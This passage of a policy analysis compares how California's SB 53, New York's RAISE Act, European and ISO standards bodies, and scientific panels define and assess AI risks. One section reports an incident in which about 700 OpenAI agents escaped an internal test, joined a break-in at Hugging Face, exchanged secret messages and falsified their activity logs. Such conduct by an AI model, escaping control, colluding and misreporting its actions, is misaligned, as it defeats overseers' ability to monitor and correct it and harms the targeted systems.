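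He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues advised legislators to focus on marginal risk. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the bill's definition as an application of that advice. They argued that a search engine might lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one.

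Marginal risk can justify including weapons, but it does not explain the law's other choices. The same analysis describes deepfakes, bias and privacy violations as harms that had already occurred, and calls widespread harm by malicious actors and loss of human control "less-established". The law covers only risks from the less-established group. The staff did not explain why the others did not count as marginal risks, although a realistic deepfake that anyone can make in a minute would seem to qualify.

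The developers' own practice explains the selection better. In its findings, the Legislature names three dangers, "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", which closely match the three domains in which the Frontier Model Forum saw an emerging consensus. It also describes safety frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily. According to Wiener's press release, SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic supported the bill and told the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Legislators' public reasons for the law thus relied heavily on what companies were already doing. This doesn't prove that they copied the categories from companies, since experts outside the industry had warned of the same dangers.

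An earlier analysis by the same committee, *SB 53* (July 2025), shows how much legislators changed the wording over one summer.

| Element | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattack | Model conducts or assists in one | Model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
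| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |

Halving the required number of casualties widened the definition, but the other changes narrowed it. Suppose a model running a scam without supervision takes $1,000 from each of two million people, for a total of $2 billion. The July text would have counted this as a "scheme", but under the final text a developer could argue that it was two million incidents, each far too small to qualify. The final definition excludes an attack that a criminal directs personally after using a model to write the malware.

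The committee attributed the narrowing of the bill to "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology companies had lobbied for a weaker law. Legislators also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made reports on internal use confidential. This record is better than the European one in that anyone can compare the dated drafts and see which groups supported or opposed the bill, but it does not show who asked for which changes.

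There was also little time to examine the result. The last major amendments are dated 5 September, the committee met on the 11th, and the Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on the 12th, according to the Senate's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

By then the remaining dispute was mostly about whom the law should cover. Three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet) objected that a revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt small companies with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They had a good argument, because the working group had itself cautioned against thresholds based on company size. In their letter, the trade groups also disputed penalties, trade secrets and whistleblower rules,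 but they did not challenge the three routes to harm.

### How New York adopted California's text

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a different term, "critical harm". The threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency* (2025). The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A one in 200 chance of a disaster could well be a foreseeable and material risk without the disaster being probable.

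Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill unless California's law replaced its entire text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, she and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of California's wording and kept several of New York's provisions. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it.

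New York ended up with a broader definition of catastrophe and lower fines. The original bill allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final figures are $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

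CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and international rules are converging on published safety frameworks for a set of severe harms. New York's agreement with California adds little evidence that the list of harms is right, because it came from a governor's insistence on uniformity rather than from two legislatures examining the dangers separately.

### Binding companies to their own documents

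SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In its framework, each developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must also describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

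The law requires companies to describe an approach but does not make any particular standard compulsory. A company could arguably comply by writing that it had considered an international standard and found it unsuitable. The law also does not define "industry-consensus best practices" or name a body that can declare them. The Frontier Model Forum's reports are an obvious candidate, and all five companies that Brookings names belong to the Forum or have a parent company that does. The companies the law covers can therefore write much of the guidance it refers to.

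These laws make the distinction between developer-led and consensus-based lists less clear. Legislators decide which disasters count and how large they must be, while companies decide which model abilities would signal such a disaster, how to test for them and what to do about the results. If a company breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

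The arrangement gives a company's commitments legal weight, but it encourages vague ones, because precise commitments are easier to break. A company may lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends required transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument is a reasonable case for letting companies revise their tests, but it does not settle whether legislators chose the right harms, which companies cannot change under SB 53.

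No one is required to revisit that choice regularly. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but its review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk". Adding a new route to harm would therefore take a new law, and probably another round of lobbying.

Verification is also weak. Singer and colleagues say the approach trusts companies to manage risks and empowers government to check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check those claims, leaving the attorney general to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. This objection fits the law's text better, since legislators removed the audits. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen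 outside evaluation.

Their report also shows how small the group of advisers is. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group and helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic. One of its outside advisers has joined OpenAI, and another of its writers has joined the state office that receives incident reports. The report discloses all three moves. They make it harder to treat expert advice to the state as wholly separate from the industry, though they do not show that anyone slanted the work.

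### The first serious test

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face after escaping an internal test. Some had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

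The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer can count without an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The July draft did not require increased risk. It would probably have covered the agents' falsified logs, because they were taking a hacking test, not one designed to elicit deception.

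Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The emergency services office replied that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the law fairly, but in this incident a model had evaded control, which is one of the three routes legislators had listed. The state still had no right to a report because nobody had been hurt. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators whose access OpenAI had limited.

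### Both laws in late 2026

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies have published frameworks, but the public cannot see their incident reports or their summaries of risks from internal use. The state's first anonymised account of incidents is due in January 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the OpenAI break-in. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53.

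New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York will also exempt incident reports from its public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027.

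President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). A draft federal bill released in June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If Congress passed the bill in that form, state law might no longer require developers to follow their published frameworks, but their duties under the EU's AI Act would continue.

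## How formal standards bodies agree on AI risks

California requires large developers to describe how they use international standards, but lets them choose which ones to follow. Standards have more legal force under the EU's AI Act. If a company follows a European standard that the European Commission has approved, regulators presume that its product meets the part of the Act that the standard covers. Standards bodies define consensus in writing, which most groups that claim a consensus on AI risks do not do.

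### General agreement without sustained opposition

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many AI standards together. Their shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC Guide 2, defines consensus as general agreement in which no important group of interested parties keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The process must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. The guide notes that consensus need not mean unanimity.

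Suppose a committee is drafting a clause that would require bias tests for hiring software. If one delegate dislikes the clause but stops arguing after two meetings, the committee has consensus. If delegates from across the software industry keep objecting, it does not, and the chair has to look for a compromise. The definition has no test for which interests are "important", so the chair has some discretion. Groups with no delegate, which might include disabled jobseekers, cannot sustain their opposition, so the committee can reach consensus without hearing from them.

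The World Trade Organization (WTO) takes an interest in standards because countries can use them to keep out foreign goods. In 2000 a WTO committee agreed on six principles for international standards:

- *Transparency*: interested parties can easily find out about planned work, drafts and results, and have time to comment.
- *Openness*: the standards bodies of all WTO members can join on equal terms.
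- *Impartiality and consensus*: the procedure does not favour any supplier, country or region.
- *Effectiveness and relevance*: standards respond to regulatory and market needs, and their makers review outdated ones.
- *Coherence*: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- *Development dimension*: developing countries get help to take part.

The openness principle is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns national standards bodies. ISO could meet it without admitting a single charity.

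### From proposal to published standard

ISO has one member per country, such as DIN in Germany and SFS in Finland. Companies and charities take part through these national bodies, which appoint experts and cast the votes. The ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook ISO shares with IEC, set out the stages of developing a standard.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone proposes a new standard | Two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve, and several offer experts |
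| Working draft | A small group of experts writes the text | The group considers the text ready |
| Committee stage | National bodies comment and the committee revises | Consensus |
| Enquiry | National bodies consult at home, comment and vote | At least two-thirds of the committee's voting members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final ballot | National bodies vote on the finished text | The same two thresholds |

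The limit on votes against can block a text that most countries want. If 18 of 25 voting members (72%) support a draft, it still fails because the other 28% oppose it.

A national body can appeal to ISO's Technical Management Board, and then to its Council, if it thinks a committee broke the rules or that a decision harms trade, safety, health or the environment. The drafting process for the European Code had no comparable appeals procedure. However, a charity that loses an argument in an ISO committee has to persuade its national body to appeal.

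In Europe, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, follow a similar path. The European Commission requests a standard, national bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance applies only after that. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the European Parliament or a member state can still object after publication, and that the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

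### A procedure for finding risks

ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on managing AI risks, came out in 2023. It is non-binding guidance that adapts the general risk-management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that risk identification in standards of this kind "does not specify a set of risks". Instead, these standards give users steps and things to consider.

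A company that sells software for ranking job applications would start by listing the interests it wants to protect, both its own and applicants'. It would look for sources of risk, such as training data from years when employers mostly hired men. It would then describe what could happen, for example that the software ranks women lower. Next, it would record the controls already in place and work out the consequences. The standard's annexes suggest objectives to consider, such as fairness and safety, and sources of risk, such as a high degree of automation.

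Two careful companies could follow these steps and produce different lists. One might notice that its software penalises gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill. The other might overlook this, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the omission.

Other standards describe techniques for finding hazards. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a design part by part and ask what would happen if there were more, less or none of something. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a failure and work backwards to its possible causes. According to the 2025 memo by Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have done little to explore how well such techniques work for the most advanced AI, especially for discovering new risks. So these standards do not yet give developers a proven way to improve their weak search for unknown risks.

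The European draft on AI risk management, prEN 18228, has a similar design. It describes a process for identifying hazards, estimating and controlling the risks, and checking that the controls work. According to the scope on the Greek standards body ELOT's *AI Risk Management* page, the draft "requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability". It does not set the acceptable level, so the company chooses how much risk to accept as well as which risks to list.

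The AI Act limits both choices. Legislators decided which uses count as high-risk, including hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and required companies to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft repeats those three categories, and it also explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). A company selling hiring software would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring discrimination, whereas the European Code allows developers of general-purpose models to leave it out. But that protection comes from the legislators, and the committee could not have removed it.

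The European standards also concern AI systems for particular high-risk uses. They do not specify whether the developer of a general-purpose model should track risks from biological weapons or automated AI research.

Standards and laws can define "risk" differently. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, was unsuitable for meeting the EU AI Act's quality management requirement, partly because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk. ISO 31000, for example, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company using that standard usually considers its own objectives. A company that uses hiring software might worry about a lawsuit, whereas the Act addresses harm to the applicant. If applicants never discover that the software treated them unfairly, the company may face little risk even though the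 harm to them is large.

It makes sense for a committee to agree on a procedure rather than a list of specific harms, because the same standard has to serve makers of medical software, exam-marking tools and border-control systems, and each harm listed could give someone a reason for sustained opposition. But general wording can fail the Commission's final check, which requires text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. About a dozen officials reviewed all the European drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

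### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. A January 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 committee members and reported that 55% came from companies or consultancies.

The Commission had no official statistics, but it gave the Ombudsman contrasting results from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to those results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

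These counts conflict less than they seem to. In Corporate Europe Observatory's study, 45% of the experts did not come from companies or consultancies, so a small difference in classification could make this group a majority. A freelance consultant could count as a consultancy in one study and as an independent in the other. The questionnaire also relied on self-reporting, and its results are on a platform the public cannot access. Neither count shows who wrote the text. One expert whose employer pays for two days of drafting a week may influence it more than five who read the drafts in their spare time.

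In response to the charge that industry dominates the standards work, the Commission said that the work needs people with industrial expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. As with the Code, this argument suits technical questions better than decisions about how a company may judge a risk to fundamental rights, because the people who bear that risk are not the standards' users.

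EU law gives four organisations a formal place in European standard-setting. They can send representatives to committees but cannot vote as national bodies do. The EU also funds them, and the amounts in the table are annual averages for all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management |
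| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

This is a stronger position than civil society groups had in the drafting of the Code, where most had to compete online for a chance to ask a question. SBS leads the group that drafts the risk management standard, so large technology companies do not control every important post. But small companies also sell AI and may share larger companies' interest in light requirements. Three other groups take an active part: the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet, and Algorithm Audit.

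Time is the main burden of taking part. A European Commission evaluation, cited in the Commission's reply, found that EU money mostly offsets the four organisations' costs, but that the length of the process and the need for specialist skills still make it hard for them to contribute. Other groups may have no such funding. Reading the documents can also cost money. DIN (2026) sells the draft risk management standard from €173.40. Microsoft can easily afford that, but the fees add up for a charity that wants to follow several standards.

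### What outsiders can see

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in their work. Participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took part or who those people work for. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers, but the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did not hold the agendas, minutes or experts' affiliations.

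Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants disclose their clients. Its legal argument drew on two judgments by the EU's highest court. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request to support EU legislation, as part of EU law. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them.

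The Commission answered that a standard has legal effects only after the Official Journal refers to it, and that the judgments therefore do not cover drafts or minutes. This legal argument is reasonable, and the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in April 2026 that the court had not ruled on such documents. But readers cannot tell from the finished standard which company proposed a clause or who objected.

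Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so. The decision is good evidence that the Commission's checks are real, but it does not show that the committee is balanced, and outsiders still have no public record from which to judge.

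### How the timetable slipped

The Commission first requested the AI standards on 22 May 2023, before the AI Act was final. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported that they were due by August 2025 but would slip to 2026. The draft on cybersecurity, for example, should have reached the enquiry stage by 27 August 2025. It got there on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

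In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. CEN and CENELEC would also skip the formal vote on any draft that national bodies approved at the enquiry stage.

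The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. They had also consulted the four organisations with a formal place in the system.

However, these rules make the enquiry less useful. If a draft passes and the formal vote is skipped, the committee will address the comments only in the next version of the standard. If an equality body commented that the risk management draft overlooks people who belong to two minorities at once, companies could still rely on the uncorrected first version, even if the comment was correct and nobody opposed it. The definition of consensus calls for an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments, but in this case that effort would come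 after publication.

Legislators also gave companies more time. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the final text, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the main duties for high-risk systems would have begun. It moved the start of those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery.

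In Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators partly blamed the "delayed preparation" of the standards for making compliance more burdensome than expected. They also cited countries' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires. People whom an AI system treats unfairly must therefore wait up to sixteen months longer for the Act's protections, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

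The search for consensus was not the only cause of the delay. The committee began work on the request while legislators were still changing the Act, and it had to cover fundamental rights, which product standards have rarely covered. The Commission also found the main international management standard unsuitable, so the committee could not adopt it. A small group of officials would have faced the same problems, although it could have settled disagreements faster.

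### The case for a slow procedure

A slow process gives more people the chance to find mistakes in a standard. This matters because a company that follows an approved European standard gets a legal benefit even if the standard is poor. A slow process also helps companies that spend years designing a medical device, because the rules are less likely to change halfway. Appeals are useful only if the people hearing them have time to consider them.

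Aviation standards, developed through patient work, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, according to the 2025 memo by Ziosi and colleagues. That is about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. But aviation engineers worked on machines that changed gradually, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

ISO reviews its standards every five years, so the 2023 standard on AI risk management would normally come up for review in 2028. Developers can revise their own policies much faster, as Anthropic has done. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues write that the science of the most advanced AI has no stable consensus on which to base a standard. A committee could wait through several generations of models for that consensus, or risk writing a temporary opinion into the standard.

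As AI advances, lists of its risks go out of date faster than procedures for finding them. A list of dangerous abilities written in early 2023 would probably have missed much of what AI agents can do now, but the advice to look for sources of risk, possible events and consequences still applies to agents. Formal standards are therefore better suited to setting out how a company must search for risks, record its reasons and answer objections than to maintaining a list. A faster body still needs to name new dangers, because a company can follow a good procedure and overlook one.

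### The standards in December 2026

The first European standard for the AI Act now in use is EN 18286, on quality management, which covers how a company organises and documents its work on high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). This was nearly three and a half years after the Commission's first request. Experts wrote the European Code in nine months, but it is voluntary and did not require a vote by national bodies.

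The risk management standard, which is the most directly relevant to how companies identify risks, is further behind. The committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, which began in May 2026. Finland's comment period ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS (2026), and DIN scheduled Germany's for 11 September to 11 November. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the cybersecurity standard on 12 January 2027. The Commission will then have to assess each standard before companies can rely on it, with less than a year left until the first postponed duties begin.

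## How scientific panels assess AI risks

A scientific panel only describes the evidence, so a government or company that dislikes a finding can ignore it. Standards committees, by contrast, negotiate rules that companies may later have to follow. Two international panels now assess AI risks: the one that writes the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The EU has a third panel, which advises the regulator and can issue a warning about a particular model.

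### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the report at the Bletchley summit. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has ultimate responsibility for the text. It has more than thirty writers, mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profits. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute to which Bengio also belongs, provide the secretariat. In their account of the process, Bengio and colleagues give no criteria for choosing the writers.

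Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. According to the published list, 29 countries, including China, India, Nigeria and Ukraine, nominated a representative, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not listed. The nominees give "technical feedback only", and the report does not endorse any policy.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and 30 civil society organisations. "Civil society" is a loose label here, since one of these organisations is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies. The writers consider all comments and use them "where appropriate".

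In an ISO committee, sustained opposition from an important group would delay a clause. A government's nominee who thinks this report exaggerates loss of control can only write a comment, which the writers may disregard. The process has no formal place for a minority opinion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points", and they describe both sides where researchers in general disagree, as economists do about AI's effect on jobs. But readers cannot see which reviewer objected to what. The arrangement keeps governments from weakening the text, but it relies heavily on the writers' judgement.

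### Eight risks, graded in words

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, writes that the change followed extensive consultation and that the narrower report would complement the UN panel's work. That is a sensible division of labour, but the UN panel had no members yet when the report came out in early February 2026, so for several months neither body had a current assessment of bias.

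The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, grades its findings with fixed terms. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. Bengio and colleagues use ordinary language instead and set out the gaps in the evidence for each risk.

| Risk | Main evidence | Main limit or open question |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and intimate imagery | People already use AI for all of these | Little systematic data on how common or severe they are |
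| Influence and manipulation | In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as well as human writing does | Real-world use is documented but not widespread |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; in one competition an agent found 77% of the flaws in real software | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far material barriers still stop people |
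| Unreliable output | Models invent facts and write faulty code | Current methods do not make failures rare enough for many high-stakes uses |
| Loss of control | Models more often recognise tests and find loopholes in them | Current systems lack the capabilities to pose the risk |
| Job losses | Some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations; no effect on overall employment | Economists disagree about the size of future effects |
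| Weaker human autonomy | Early signs that relying on AI weakens critical thinking | Only a small share of users of AI companions show more loneliness |

Ordinary language can be imprecise, since two readers can take "early evidence" to mean quite different things. But it can describe the evidence for each part of a risk separately, as the entry on weapons does. The evidence on whether a model can explain a laboratory procedure is much better than the evidence on whether a person with that explanation could make a weapon. A single grade of "medium confidence" for the whole category would hide this difference. Company frameworks rarely separate the two questions so plainly in their reasons for including a category.

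### How the UN panel got its members

The UN General Assembly founded the UN panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

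States considered a May 2025 draft under which a committee of twenty would have appointed the panel's members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Member states would have nominated half of the committee and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest. In the final version, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution bars UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies.

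Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep disclosing them. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, though donations to the panel must be public. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

About 2,600 people applied to join the UN's AI panel, according to the Inquirer. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of members by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the objections. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported creating a panel but objected to the Russian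 expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The United States objected to the UN assessing AI at all, which is not evidence that the panel's members are biased. Two of them are American. Ukraine's objection is more specific, and published declarations of interest would help outsiders judge it. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to agree on and publish a procedure for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The panel's first report describes its meetings but not how members settled disagreements.

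### Seven domains in three months

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than sixty online. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) divides its findings into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
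- security, systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

The report represents a "broad consensus", but members do not have to endorse every point. The panel is also mandated to record disagreements, which it does best in economics. One study it cites found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Another found that AI had almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages in Denmark. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, and that the evidence does not yet support a clear view of the labour market.

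The panel also lists subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on economic growth, its environmental harm, whether governance measures work, and how much AI helps people without state backing misuse biology or chemistry. The panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise required for such misuse, but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". Most companies treat this risk as a core category. A risk can belong on a list even when its size is unknown, but the panel's wording is a reason to be wary of any company that claims to have measured this one precisely.

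Parts of the report show signs of haste. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body gives a figure of roughly 60% compared with 1940, and only for the United States. A more serious inconsistency concerns elections. The panel refers in one passage to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes", but fifteen pages later it describes the cases far more cautiously, noting that experts dispute whether AI interference explains them. The later description reflects the evidence better. Outside review might have caught the discrepancy, but the panel planned its wider consultation with external experts for after publication.

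The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked faster still in September. On the 21st, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, it released its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* as an "advance unedited version", to be updated at the same web address with earlier versions listed below. According to the panel, no one at the UN had to approve the findings.

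The panel produced its assessment in about the time an ISO committee takes to vote on whether to start a project. But it has no investigators and cannot compel a company to hand over records, so it relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed, an investigation by METR, and earlier research. The quality of a fast assessment like this is limited by the access companies give to outsiders.

### What the panels cover and companies leave out

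The last column of the table shows which of the three companies' frameworks described earlier track each harm.

| Kind of harm | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN preliminary report | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Mainly as a gap in the evidence | All three |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No section | No section | Google DeepMind only |
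| Cyberattacks | Own section | Covered | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Loss of control | Own section | Covered | Anthropic and Google DeepMind; OpenAI only studies it |
| Automated AI research | As a possible cause of faster progress | Covered, as making control harder | All three |
| Manipulation | Own section | Covered | Google DeepMind only |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Within criminal uses | Covered | None |
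| Job losses | Own section | Covered | None |
| Dependence on chatbots | Within human autonomy | Covered, including deaths | None |
| Discrimination, privacy, environment | Dropped after 2025 | Covered | None |
| Concentration of power | No section | Covered | None |
| Poor performance in most languages | Mentioned briefly | Covered | None |

There is strong evidence for several of the harms that companies leave out. The UN panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in eleven countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It describes court cases over the suicides of teenagers who had formed attachments to chatbots. It also covers harms that people in rich, English-speaking countries seldom notice. For example, machine translation has rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern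 Ethiopia. Such an error could kill a patient, but a safety framework that covers only events causing thousands of deaths would never include it.

The panels can list a broad range of risks because they attach no duties to the list. Neither says how persuasive, or how skilled at hacking, a model must be before its developer should delay a release. The UN panel criticizes developers for defining their own thresholds "without standardized evaluation or external verification", but it does not propose any itself. A developer could accept every finding in both reports without changing its practices. Scientists have shown that other harms are real, but not that companies' lists are too short, because a release threshold may not be the right tool for every harm. A threshold could suit a chatbot's responses to suicidal users, which testers can measure before release, but it would be much less suited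 to the concentration of chip-making in a few firms.

The UN list also has a large gap. Before any scientists joined the panel, states in the General Assembly limited it to the non-military domain, so it does not assess autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological risks.

### Does consensus understate risk?

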